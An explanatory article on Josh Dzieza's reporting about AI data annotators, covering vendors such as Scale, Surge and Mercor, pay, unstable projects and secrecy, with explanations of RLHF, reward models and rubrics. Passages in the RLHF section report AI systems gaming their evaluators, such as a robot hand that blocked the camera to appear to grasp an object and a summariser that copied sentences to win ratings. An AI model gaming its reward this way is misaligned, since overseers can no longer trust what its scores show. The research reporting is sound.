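# Josh Dzieza's reporting on the people who produce AI training data

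## Who is Josh Dzieza, and what has he reported about AI's data workers?

Josh Dzieza is a feature writer and investigations editor at The Verge, an American technology news site. Since 2023 he has written three long articles about the people who label, write and grade the data that AI companies use to train their systems. Two of the articles were joint projects with New York Magazine. He joined The Verge in 2014, according to his author page there, *Josh Dzieza*. Before that he was a reporter at the Daily Beast, an editor at Newsweek and a freelancer, according to his contributor page at MIT Technology Review, *Josh Dzieza*.

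His earlier subjects included Amazon marketplace sellers, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn's failed factory in Wisconsin, and couriers who deliver food for app companies in New York. The courier story is closest to his later work on data workers, because in both trades an app assigns jobs one at a time to people the company does not count as employees. Dzieza has won a Loeb Award, an American prize for business journalism, and a 2016 Science in Society Journalism Award for a story about migratory beekeepers, which WPR's *Josh Dzieza* also mentions.

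### Annotation and the companies that sell it

Annotation is labelling, writing or grading data so that developers can train an AI system on it. In a simple case, an annotator goes through video from a car's camera and marks every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in each frame. One annotator in Nairobi told Dzieza that a clip of several seconds took eight hours. The system predicts labels for the same frames, and the training software adjusts it slightly to reduce the difference between its labels and the annotator's. After many rounds of this, the system can pick out cyclists in footage that nobody has labelled. For chatbots, an annotator may instead write an answer for the system to imitate, or say which of two answers is better.

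Image recognition came to depend on this labour through one large project, ImageNet. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then a professor at Princeton, suspected that image-recognition networks were held back by a lack of examples, and that they needed millions of labelled pictures rather than the tens of thousands researchers had been using. Dzieza (2023) writes in *AI Is a Lot of Work* that Li's team of undergraduates would have needed decades and millions of dollars to label that many. Li found thousands of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website where people around the world do small tasks for low pay, and they produced the ImageNet dataset. In 2012 a neural network using this dataset won an annual recognition contest by such a wide margin that the field soon adopted the method. Dzieza's account is brief and gives the labels most of the credit. Faster chips also mattered, though they would have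 been little use without the labelled pictures.

Dzieza and his colleague Hayden Field (2025) describe in *Feeding the machine* how later advances created new demand for labels. The push for self-driving cars brought business to new companies whose workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones, and the chatbots that followed ChatGPT required people to rate their answers. Rating is harder to assign to untrained workers, since judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training.

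AI developers buy much of this work from data vendors. A developer specifies the data it wants, and the vendor recruits, trains and tests annotators, assigns the tasks, checks the results and delivers them in batches. In 2023 Dzieza found that vendors were organized quite differently. CloudFactory ran offices like call centres in Kenya and Nepal, while Mechanical Turk and Clickworker let anyone sign up and start. Scale AI, which Alexandr Wang founded in 2016 at 19, was somewhere in between. Anyone could register, but they had to pass exams and training courses and were then monitored as they worked. Surge AI, which the data scientist Edwin Chen started in 2020, sought fewer, better-qualified people. Mercor started in 2023 as an automated service for recruiting overseas software engineers, and moved into training data once AI developers began asking it for professionals.

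Many annotators never learn the vendor's name. Scale's workers knew the vendor as Remotasks, and neither company's website mentioned the other. A man Dzieza calls Joe had trained hundreds of people in Nairobi to work for Remotasks before he learned of its connection to Scale from Dzieza.

### The three articles

Some of this was public before Dzieza wrote about it. Early in 2023, Billy Perrigo of Time reported that the vendor Sama paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to teach ChatGPT to recognise toxic content. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* is an interview about an earlier investigation of outsourced technology work, which found that traumatised workers earned as little as $1.50 an hour and that a company crushed their attempt to form a union. In 2021, Google researchers published a study of how little prestige data work has in the industry.

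Dzieza's reporting was broader than Time's, which concerned one vendor and one kind of task. His article *AI Is a Lot of Work*, which The Verge published on 20 June 2023, covered many kinds of annotation on several platforms, in Kenya and the United States. His central claim is that annotation is a lasting part of making AI, and that the industry keeps the very large number of people who do it out of sight. New York magazine ran the same text as "AI Is a Lot of Work" in its print issue of 19 June to 2 July 2023 and as "Inside the AI Factory" on its website, the title the blog Pixel Envy used when linking to it. The Verge seems to have used the second title as well, judging by a link that the web developer Baldur Bjarnason saved three days after publication.

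Dzieza and Field published *Feeding the machine* on 15 December 2025. They argue that the companies selling training data are among the few profitable ones in AI, because the leading developers now pay professionals in one field after another to specify what good work looks like.

Dzieza published *You Could Be Next* on 10 March 2026, again with New York Magazine, which titled it "The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers". In it, he claims that educated people who have lost work, some of them to AI, are taking insecure jobs teaching AI to do what they used to do.

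The typical worker in Dzieza's reporting changed between the first article and the last. Joe was a recent graduate in a city where jobs were scarce, and his recruits labelled clothes in selfies and motorcycles in laser scans. The 2026 article opens with Katya, a former freelance journalist whose job in content marketing had disappeared, and also features a writer for reality television, a graphic designer in her fifties and a linguist with a master's degree. Dzieza had already reported the start of this shift in 2023. Joe's training camps in Kenya closed as the tasks moved to other countries, and in May of that year Scale began advertising for people with experience in accounting, nutrition, physics and poetry. In the 2026 article, Dzieza found that American lawyers and screenwriters faced the same sudden stoppages and secrecy as the people doing simple tasks in poorer countries.

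In 2023, Dzieza wrote that three plain-looking job sites, Taskup.ai, DataAnnotation.tech and Gethybrid.io, appeared to belong to Surge. Chen would neither confirm nor deny it. By December 2025, Dzieza and Field were describing Data Annotation Tech as Surge's platform without qualification.

Dzieza has also written about other subjects related to AI. In 2024 he published features on the ships that repair undersea internet cables and on people's relationships with AI companions. A February 2026 article explains that AI models misread PDFs because the format stores instructions for drawing a page, with text not necessarily in reading order, so software jumbles columns and mistakes footnotes for body text. Developers wanted the reports and textbooks stored as PDFs for training data, and researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, found roughly 1.3 billion PDFs in a web archive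 and extracted three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from them. In April 2026 he interviewed the journalist Katrina Manson about Project Maven, the US military's AI targeting programme. In May he reported that AI-written research papers were swamping academic journals. This was still the newest article on his Verge page in June 2026. The managing editor of *Security Dialogue* was receiving twice as many submissions as a year before, and sometimes wrote to 20 possible reviewers without getting a reply. Journals are short of people who know enough to judge the work, a shortage that is also common in annotation.

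### Reception

American broadcasters soon covered the first article. Ari Shapiro interviewed Dzieza for NPR six days after publication, and NPR Illinois published the conversation as *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans helping to train AI* (2023). Shapiro asked whether any of the workers felt well treated. Dzieza said that some enjoyed the work, and that he had met Americans who earned $30 an hour or more for reading chatbot answers. Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023) followed two days after the NPR interview, and Vox's podcast Today, Explained made an episode with him, *Inside the AI factory*.

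The Online Journalism Awards have twice named the reporting a finalist among medium-sized newsrooms. The 2023 article was a finalist for technology reporting in 2024, under the entry *AI Is a Lot of Work*, and the two later articles were finalists in the AI category in 2026, under the entry *The invisible labor of AI*. The newsroom wrote the warm description in the later entry, so it isn't evidence of what the judges thought. The description also gives $10 billion a year as the cost of what Mercor supplies, whereas Dzieza and Field give "over $10 billion" as a rough estimate of what all AI developers together spend on training data.

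Longreads, a site that recommends long journalism, picked the March 2026 article and described the work in it as "low-paying, precarious, exploitative". "Precarious" is fair, but the article is more mixed on pay. Katya said her first project paid very well, and Dzieza also met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

### How Dzieza reported them, and how far the evidence reaches

For the 2023 article, Dzieza spent six months talking to more than two dozen annotators around the world. He also signed up for Remotasks, took its unpaid introductory courses and tried to label clothing in social media photographs, which he told Marketplace he had "failed at pretty completely". He labelled traffic cones and chatted with chatbots too. He used a VPN, a service that disguises a computer's location, to see what workers in other countries were offered. Remotasks banned his account during a crackdown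 on disguised locations, presumably because of the VPN, and kept the $1.50 or so he had earned. Those few weeks of trial and error let him see the instructions and test questions himself instead of relying on descriptions.

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for the 2026 article. Most of the workers in both articles asked for pseudonyms because they feared that the platforms would drop them or otherwise retaliate. He also drew on former Scale employees, a senior employee of a large data company, researchers who study data work, vendors' spokespeople, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, and a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor. *Feeding the machine* relies mostly on executives, investors and engineers. Many of them sell data or have invested in companies that do, which gives them a financial interest in predicting that demand will keep growing.

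Interviews like these are good evidence that a practice exists and of how it works, because people who have never met and work on different platforms are unlikely to describe the same thing by coincidence. The evidence is stronger when the company agrees. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that a project "can extend, pause, or end at any time", and attributed many of the complaints to workers expecting a full-time job. Mercor and its critics therefore agree almost entirely on what the arrangement is, but disagree about whether it is fair. Dzieza also had written material, including messages from Mercor's internal chat and the wording of a confidentiality agreement.

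No one can work out an average from such a sample. Mercor says that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so even if all 30 of Dzieza's interviewees in 2026 had worked there, they would have made up about one in a thousand. He makes the same point about Surge in the 2023 article, where he calls the workers he met a small sample of the 100,000 Chen claimed. Neither article explains how he found his interviewees, and disappointed workers are probably overrepresented. Someone whom a platform has cut off without a reason has more cause to talk to a reporter than someone on a steady project, and less to lose by breaking a confidentiality agreement. However, several of his sources were still working, and a few liked the job. Dzieza writes that nearly every worker he spoke to had seen demands rise and pay fall as projects went on. This is solid evidence about those 30 people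 but only suggestive about the thousands of others.

The size of the workforce is even less certain. In the article, Dzieza cites a Google Research paper for an order-of-magnitude estimate of "millions", and on NPR he said he had heard that number a lot and that people considered it safe.

Annotators can describe their tasks and pay, but because of secrecy they often do not know whose AI they are training or what becomes of their work. Victor, as Dzieza calls him, began working for Remotasks as a student in Nairobi and did not know which company's chatbot he was helping to train. Dzieza noticed that the instructions for one of his tasks were nearly identical to OpenAI's, and inferred that Victor had likely been training ChatGPT. OpenAI did not comment on how many people annotate for its models, where they live or what they earn.

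## What do the workers do, and how does it shape an AI model?

### Labelling pictures

When Dzieza tried labelling clothes for Remotasks, the instructions looked simple. He had to label anything a real person could wear, including dresses on mannequins but not the robot C-3PO or a cartoon shoe with eyes. One test question showed a picture of a magazine with photographs of women in dresses. He reasoned that nobody can wear a photograph, but the dresses counted as clothes. In the next picture, a woman was taking a selfie in a mirror, and the reflections of her blouse and shorts also counted. By the time he reached the paid work, the instructions had grown to 43 printed pages. Annotators had to label shoes but not flippers, leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armour or towels, even if someone was wearing the towel.

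These odd rules make sense because training pushes the model to match the annotators' labels. Suppose 1,000 patches of an image collection look like shirts, but 200 of them are reflections, and annotators have labelled only the 800 real shirts. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, its best prediction for every patch is an 80% chance of a shirt, so the unlabelled reflections make it less sure about real shirts. The same thing happens if annotators disagree about reflections, so the customer needs one rule that everyone follows, even if it seems strange.

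Dzieza writes that a shirt and its reflection are "perfectly identical" to the AI. This is a slight overstatement, because a mirror usually has a frame, and a model with enough consistent examples could learn to use the frame to tell them apart. But somebody would have to pay for those examples, and a rule to label every reflection is probably cheaper.

The rules multiply because nobody can foresee all the cases. A former Scale employee said the rules start out fairly simple, but then the engineers get back a thousand images, notice what they overlooked and begin to argue. Annotators have to decide whether a wicker bowl full of apples is a "decorative bowl", or whether to label traffic-control directors eating lunch on the pavement. Some gaps matter much more. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Dzieza writes that its software was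 supposed to avoid both cyclists and pedestrians but could not handle someone who didn't fit clearly into either category.

### Teaching a chatbot by comparison

Chatbot training relies on people's judgement as well as on rules. A woman in Texas whom Dzieza calls Anna joined a Slack room of 1,500 people working on a project code-named Dolphin, and later discovered that they were training Sparrow, a chatbot from Google DeepMind. She talked to it all day about science-fiction novels, children's riddles and whatever else she could think of. Sparrow gave two responses to each message, and she picked the better one and explained her choice. If both were bad, she could write her own, which she did about half the time.

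Anna's choices fed into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually begins with contractors writing examples of good behaviour, such as questions with correct answers, or requests for help with a crime followed by polite refusals. The chatbot trains on these examples until it can imitate them. People like Anna then compare the answers it produces, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. In the last stage, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

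The reward model turns choices into scores with a formula that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied to simulated robots and Atari games. It comes from a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparison, and works much like Elo ratings in chess. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

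With rA = 1.2 and rB = 0.2, the difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A with probability 1/1.37, or about 73% of the time. Only the difference counts, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction. During training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option Anna picks. If she picks A, the penalty is about 0.31. If she picks B, it is about 1.31, and the software moves the two scores closer together.

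One safeguard is needed in the last stage, because a chatbot that chases the score alone can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a charge for moving away from the original model:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the chatbot's current probability of producing the answer, ρ is the original model's probability of producing it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points.

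The second model is meant to save human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice. But people have to keep making comparisons as the model changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

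In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave raters another kind of task. They wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked raters to trick it into breaking one of them. They trained a separate reward model to predict rule-breaking and used its score alongside the one for preference. Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

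### What a model learns from these choices

Dzieza cautions that a model trained with RLHF to be accurate is learning to imitate text that people marked as accurate, and may pick up the confident tone without the facts. He writes that it is not learning what accuracy is or how to check its answers against logic or outside sources.

The part about outside sources applies poorly to Sparrow, the chatbot Anna was training. Glaese and colleagues trained it to search Google and show raters the passage it had used. Raters said whether each answer was plausible and whether the passage supported it, and Sparrow learned from their choices when to search. Its decisions about whether an answer needed evidence matched theirs about 90% of the time.

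Raters still did not have to check whether a source was right. They found Sparrow's answers plausible and supported in 78% of the cases where it gave evidence. But when a user insisted that women could not park, Sparrow quoted a clickbait article saying that researchers had found men to be better at it. Some of the researchers checked the facts themselves in 100 ordinary conversations and rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but added that anyone trying to get a false answer from it would have little trouble. So Dzieza was wrong to say that this kind of training cannot teach a model to consult sources, but right that the reward depends on what raters find convincing.

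His best-known example is a simulated robot hand that fooled the people judging it by moving between an object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI reported this in 2017, along with a remedy that Dzieza leaves out. The evaluators were willing and competent but could not see enough, so the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help them judge depth. This worked because everyone knows what a successful grasp looks like, but a clearer view would not help a rater who does not know whether a legal argument is sound.

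Dzieza also cites an early OpenAI paper in which, he writes, the researchers agreed only 60% of the time that a summary was good. The figure is correct, but it measures how often two of the researchers, Ziegler and colleagues, picked the same text as the best of four. They did so about 60% of the time, and random guessing would have given 25%. The texts included cheerful continuations of stories as well as summaries. In later work people chose between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Both results are a little under halfway from guessing to perfect agreement, so 60% is better than it sounds. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison.

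Disagreement like this does limited damage. If people split evenly between two answers, the formula reasonably gives both answers equal scores. Errors that raters share are worse, because the reward model learns them as preferences. Ziegler's paper has an example, in which workers supplied by Scale AI compared summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. After 60,000 of their comparisons, the model was mostly copying whole sentences out of the original, which was not how the researchers had hoped it would summarise. The workers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues had told them to mark down inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is easy to check quickly. The model did become accurate, with no false statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries.

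Raters can also share a gap in their knowledge. Google had built a dataset of Reddit posts labelled by emotion, using workers in India who saw each post without its context. Dzieza reports that Surge relabelled it in 2022 with people who knew American internet culture, and they judged 30% of the labels wrong. The original workers had labelled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge sells better-qualified annotators, so it had a reason to find many errors and the exact percentage deserves some caution, but these two labels are plainly wrong. Checking whether the original workers agreed with one another might not have caught the errors, since people who all miss the same sarcasm will agree.

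### When the answers outgrow the raters

Until the early 2020s, a bad answer from a language model usually looked like gibberish. As models improve, their mistakes become harder to see, and developers need a way to supervise work that people can no longer judge easily. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Dzieza gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which stated in its launch material that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, a mistake nobody at Google caught in time.

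One response is to find raters who know more, and another is to give raters help. DeepMind's researchers met every week to rate examples themselves and discuss the hard ones. Dzieza mentions four of them debating whether Sparrow had assumed a user's gender, as a sign of how subjective the work is. One researcher thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman, but agreed that it had not when a second pointed this out. Another then noticed that Sparrow had called itself "clearly not a male" instead of saying that it had no gender. The discussion brought out what each of them had missed, and Glaese and colleagues drew a more hopeful lesson from it than Dzieza did, suggesting that a capable chatbot could one day supply such corrections.

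Surge and Anthropic tested a version of this. People answered questions about a long text with the help of an unreliable AI assistant, whose weaknesses they had to work out as they went. In another proposal, two AIs argue and a person decides which is right. Early results on AI help were mixed. Glaese and colleagues cite one study in which criticisms written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries, and another in which explanations did not make people more accurate. In 2023 John Schulman of OpenAI said it was getting "really hard for labelers to keep up with the models".

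### Rubrics, stumpers and simulated offices

Dzieza writes in *You Could Be Next* that by around the end of 2024, people in the industry feared that training on graded answers had reached a plateau. It produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. A model can try thousands of solutions, and the training software can reward the ones that pass without relying on a rater's impression.

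Some of what Dzieza and his sources said in 2023 is now out of date. He described a chatbot as "a text-prediction machine mimicking patterns in human writing". That doesn't fully describe a model that has learned by trial and error which programs run, because a working solution earns the reward even if no person has ever written one like it. Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, told him that GPT-4 could not pick out the adjectives in a text, which current models do easily. Miceli, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany who studies data work, spoke of simplifying reality for "a machine that is totally dumb". Her description fit an image classifier that had only its labels to learn from, but many of today's models can follow a written instruction about reflections without new training. Dzieza's warning about confident nonsense still applies wherever the reward depends on somebody's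 impression of an answer.

Most professional work has no equivalent of running the program. AI companies are therefore paying professionals to write rubrics, checklists of what a good answer to one particular request must contain. Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for a tenant's question about ending a lease. The answer must give the right notice period (5 points), cite the clause that sets it (3 points) and tell the tenant to give notice in writing (2 points). An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores

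(5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7

An answer that meets the second and third criteria but gets the notice period wrong scores 0.5, so training would favour the first answer. A person or another model can mark the answers, so the lawyer doesn't need to see every one. But the first answer would still score 0.7 if it also made up a court case, because no criterion covers made-up cases.

The Sparrow study suggests that a list of criteria makes judgement more consistent but leaves things out. Glaese and colleagues compared specific rules with a single general rule against harmful statements. Agreement between raters was 0.53 when they judged specific rules and 0.37 when they judged harm in general, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on the specific rules was also better at detecting violations, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. However,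 when raters tried to provoke any kind of harm in 566 conversations, at least 19 produced something that no specific rule covered, including two failures to refer suicidal people to a helpline. These numbers do not carry over directly to rubrics, because Sparrow's rules applied to every conversation and a rubric applies to only one request.

Rubrics have led to several other jobs. Some workers write the ideal answer, which the industry calls a golden output. Others write a reasoning trace, which sets out every step towards that answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The model is meant to follow these steps on similar tasks. Still others grade the rubrics.

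Developers often want rubrics only for "stumpers", requests that their model cannot yet handle, because if every attempt already gets full marks, the training software has no better attempt to reinforce. Stumpers are hard to write because models fail in unexpected places. A model may solve advanced physics problems, Dzieza writes, and then tell someone to change between train lines that do not connect. Stumpers also get harder to write as models improve. One linguist had been submitting three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried, and he was lucky to manage one a week.

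The most elaborate projects simulate whole offices. Mercor assembles a team of consultants, bankers, lawyers or teachers, gives them email accounts, calendars and a chat app, and asks them to act as a team in their own profession. They produce a hundred or more documents for an invented scenario, such as a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. One worker described several 16-hour days on such a project. A second team then gives the model tasks set in the invented company, looks for ones it fails, and writes rubrics and ideal answers for them. These tasks are presumably closer to real office work than a single question is, because the model has to find the relevant information among meeting notes and financial forecasts. Workers saw references to "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may be hundreds of these projects.

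Some workers still do simple labelling. A former online tutor whom Dzieza calls Ernest listened to recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped talking. Journalists interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describe a similar mixture. Khaleda Khan corrected the transcripts of xAI's chatbot Grok across different accents and traced how it had arrived at false claims about the news. Darius Osborne checked AI-generated videos for Meta and felt that he was "not using journalism skills at all". Bisma Farooq anonymised images and identified languages for Invisible Technologies.

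### Workers who use chatbots

Companies that sell human judgement forbid annotators to use AI, but some use it anyway. In 2023 a Kenyan annotator was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria. He told Dzieza that it let him finish $10 tasks in minutes and that he got high marks for quality. Three years later, a retail expert found that her target time for writing a stumper had fallen from eight hours to three and a half. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so they couldn't answer it, then asked another chatbot to make the wording sound more human.

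Employees of data companies told Dzieza that screening out work done with chatbots is a constant battle. He says the danger is "model collapse", the gradual decline of AI systems that train on AI-generated data. But model collapse involves training on a great deal of such data, and he gives no figure for how much of the vendors' data comes from chatbots, or for any damage it has done. Developers also use AI-generated data on purpose. Some were already training models on GPT-4's output in 2023, although Dzieza mentions a paper which found that such models may copy GPT-4's authoritative style but be less accurate.

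The harm probably depends on the task. A developer can test the retail expert's stumper on the model, and if the model fails, it matters little who thought of the request, as long as the rubric is right. The Kenyan's ratings are more worrying. The customer paid for a person's opinion and got ChatGPT's, and a reward model trained on enough such ratings would learn ChatGPT's preferences, including any mistakes it makes consistently. His high marks don't settle whether the ratings were good, because the reviewers may have missed bad ones.

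## How are the workers paid and managed, and why is the work so unstable?

### What the work pays

Most of the work on Scale's Remotasks site pays a piece rate, which is a fixed sum for each finished task however long it takes. In 2023 a task could pay from a few cents to several dollars and take seconds or hours, so annotators found their wages hard to predict. Dzieza's hourly figures for this work are therefore rough. The Mercor figures in Dzieza (2026) are firmer because Mercor advertises hourly rates.

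| Work | Place and time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling video for CloudFactory (Joe) | Nairobi, before 2019 | $1.20 |
| Remotasks, when it first arrived | Kenya | $5 to $10 |
| Remotasks | Kenya, early 2023 | $1 to $3 |
| Remotasks | United States, 2023 | $10 to $25, more for some experts |
| Sites apparently belonging to Surge | Mostly United States, 2023 | $15 to $30 |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta, through Mercor | United States, until November 2025 | $21 |
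| The same job under a new name | United States, from November 2025 | $16 |

Joe earned about $10 for eight hours' work on one short clip. He then made four times as much training recruits for Remotasks, where annotators were also paid well at first. By early 2023, Kenyan annotators were earning 40% to 90% less than the early rates, depending on which ends of the two pay ranges one compares.

Anna Franko, a spokesperson for Scale, told Dzieza that the company's economists consider the project, the skills it needs and the local cost of living "to ensure fair and competitive compensation". That could explain why a Texan earns more than a Kenyan, but not why pay fell within Kenya, where the cost of living did not drop by half. Former Scale employees gave a better explanation, saying that pay rises and falls like the price of an Uber ride, depending on how many annotators are available and how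 quickly the customer wants the data. Joe alone had trained hundreds of people, which added to the supply of annotators.

Edwin Chen of Surge said the company can pay more than its rivals because its workforce is smaller and better trained. He gave no figures, saying only that the wages were "fair and ethical". His workers' accounts partly support his claim. They earned somewhat more than Remotasks annotators in the United States, and Surge, unlike Remotasks, paid workers for taking training courses. One of them, whom Dzieza calls Lewis, often made about $30 an hour and found the work "satisfying and stimulating". Anna, who compared Sparrow's answers through Remotasks, earned about $14 an hour plus bonuses, which she preferred to $10 an hour at the local Dollar General.

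Specialists can earn far more. In May 2023, Scale was offering $45 an hour for teaching AI about law and $25 for teaching it about poetry. By February 2026, a few people were making $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). The industry also paid Joe $1.20, and with a range this wide, almost nobody's pay would be close to the average.

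The clearest pay cut in the three articles happened at Mercor. Lindsay, a graphic designer, was tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, along with about 5,000 other people. In early November 2025 Mercor announced that the project was ending because of "scope changes", although it had told workers to expect work until the end of the year. It removed them from its Slack workspace and soon emailed them an invitation to a project called Nova, which was the same job for 24% less. The new rate of $16 was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at that rate. Minimum-wage laws protect employees, and Mercor treats these workers as independent contractors, so whether it could legally pay $16 depends on whether that classification is correct, which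 is now before the courts.

### Why projects stop and start

In 2023, engineers and vendors gave Dzieza much the same explanation for the stoppages that people across the industry gave him three years later. For example, an AI developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. They work until there is enough data for a batch, and then the job pauses while the developer tests how the data affects the model. The developer may then decide it has enough data, go to another vendor, or ask for something slightly different. If it now wants data only from organic chemists, the other chemists lose their places.

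A changed order can also lead to a pay cut. Suppose a vendor has agreed a price on the assumption that a task takes two hours at $50 an hour, or $100 in wages. If the developer's new instructions add half an hour, wages rise to $125, and the agreed price doesn't cover the difference. The vendor can get back to $100 by cutting the rate to $40 an hour or by telling workers to finish in two hours anyway. Both happened to Katya, the former journalist, on her third Mercor project. It was nearly identical to her first, but she had to write stumpers as well as rubrics in the same amount of time, for $8 an hour less.

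Vendors are also in a weak position. About half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, in contracts worth $10 million or more. They often give vendors little notice of a change, sometimes because they don't yet know what data they need and sometimes because they are comparing prices. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that developers keep vendors in the dark, "so we inevitably keep the contributors in the dark".

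Workers bear the cost of idle weeks, Sonam Jindal of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, said in 2023. A vendor could pay people between batches and charge the developer for it, but it has little reason to, because independent contractors cost nothing while they wait and have no right to paid leave, overtime or unemployment benefits. Automated interviews also make it cheap to keep recruiting during a lull, and a surplus of approved workers gets any new batch done quickly. With so many workers available, Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three.

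Joe's later career suggests that the instability comes more from the market than from the character of any one company. After the training camps in Kenya closed, he rented an office in Nairobi and became a small vendor, taking contracts to label blueprints and insect-damaged fruit. He knew what unstable work was like for workers, but he had only one full-time employee and hired short-term contractors to meet deadlines, because he went weeks at a time without work from customers.

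Mercor caused some of its own problems. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had said on a podcast that treating people "incredibly well" was the most important thing in this market, and early recruits reported better pay than elsewhere and human supervisors who answered questions. Later, professionals in many fields complained of contradictory instructions from managers in their twenties. Chris, who used to draft episodes of a reality television show, says that workers who asked for guidance might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". People who had managed data companies told Dzieza that vendors often treat workers well at first to draw them away from rivals, then let conditions slip as they compete for contracts.

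Mercor's defence is that this is project work, not a full-time job. That is a reasonable explanation for the pauses, which the company does not fully control, but a poor one for why Lindsay's project ended and then reopened at a lower rate.

### Waiting for tasks and racing the clock

Because tasks appear with little or no warning and go to whoever takes them first, people arrange their lives around the queue. Victor, the student in Nairobi, got into the habit of waking about every three hours to check his. He once stayed up for 36 hours labelling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds. On Katya's second Mercor project, managers gave half an hour's notice of new tasks, and everyone "would drop what they were doing and jump on them like piranhas". Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, was told for five weeks that a project was about to start. When tasks came, they could arrive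 at seven in the evening, and she told Dzieza she had screamed at her child for interrupting.

Workers at Mindrift, a vendor that none of his three articles focuses on, describe a similar race for work. One told the Pulitzer Center that people had to post elephant emojis to show interest in a project called Elephant, and that those who were slow missed out.

Mercor also tracks its contractors with Insightful, a program that times them to the second and monitors what they do on their computers. They can lose pay for time it classes as unproductive, and after a few minutes without typing they get a prompt to confirm whether they have been working. Companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using chatbots. Chris saw colleagues admit in Slack that they had gone over the target time on a hard task, and the next day they were gone. He began switching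 Insightful off while he read instructions, and if he ran out of time he switched it off again and finished the task unpaid. Mercor's records would then have shown a hard task completed on time, which presumably made the target look reasonable. The program also did not reliably prevent chatbot use, since the retail expert who got help from ChatGPT turned it off first.

Workers on Surge's platform, Data Annotation Tech, often learn they have lost the job only when they log in to an empty dashboard, which they call "the dash of death". This happened to a Texan with a divinity degree who had been teaching voice models which tone to use with a grieving user. He found that the support button no longer worked.

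### Secrecy and bargaining

Scale and Surge say that their customers demand confidentiality. The labels a developer buys reveal what it is building, and a workforce this large would probably leak that information. Scale gave confidentiality as its reason for running Remotasks under a separate name. Projects on Remotasks had titles such as Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst, and managers at Mercor refer to the customer only as "the client". One Mercor agreement lets workers describe what they do in phrases like "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". Some workers are so afraid of breaking these rules that they disguise even the code names in public forums, writing "Poe" for a project called Raven.

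Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence is "like their pricing power" for the AI developers. Experienced workers normally get better rates by pointing to earlier work, but annotators who cannot name the customer or describe the project have little to point to, so they start the next project without seniority. Lewis made a similar point in 2023, when he said he wished he knew enough about the results of his work to make a career of it.

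McMullen probably overstates how much secrecy lowers pay. Lawyers and screenwriters can prove their qualifications without mentioning AI, yet they can still lose their places to other qualified applicants. Secrecy does more harm when workers try to share information or act together. When Nova opened, its Slack workspace had only two channels and no direct messages. Mercor's representatives quickly deleted complaints from the company's Reddit forum, so workers set up two of their own. Annotators in Kenya had already formed unofficial WhatsApp groups, where they told each other about good tasks, and Victor held video calls to show others how to do them.

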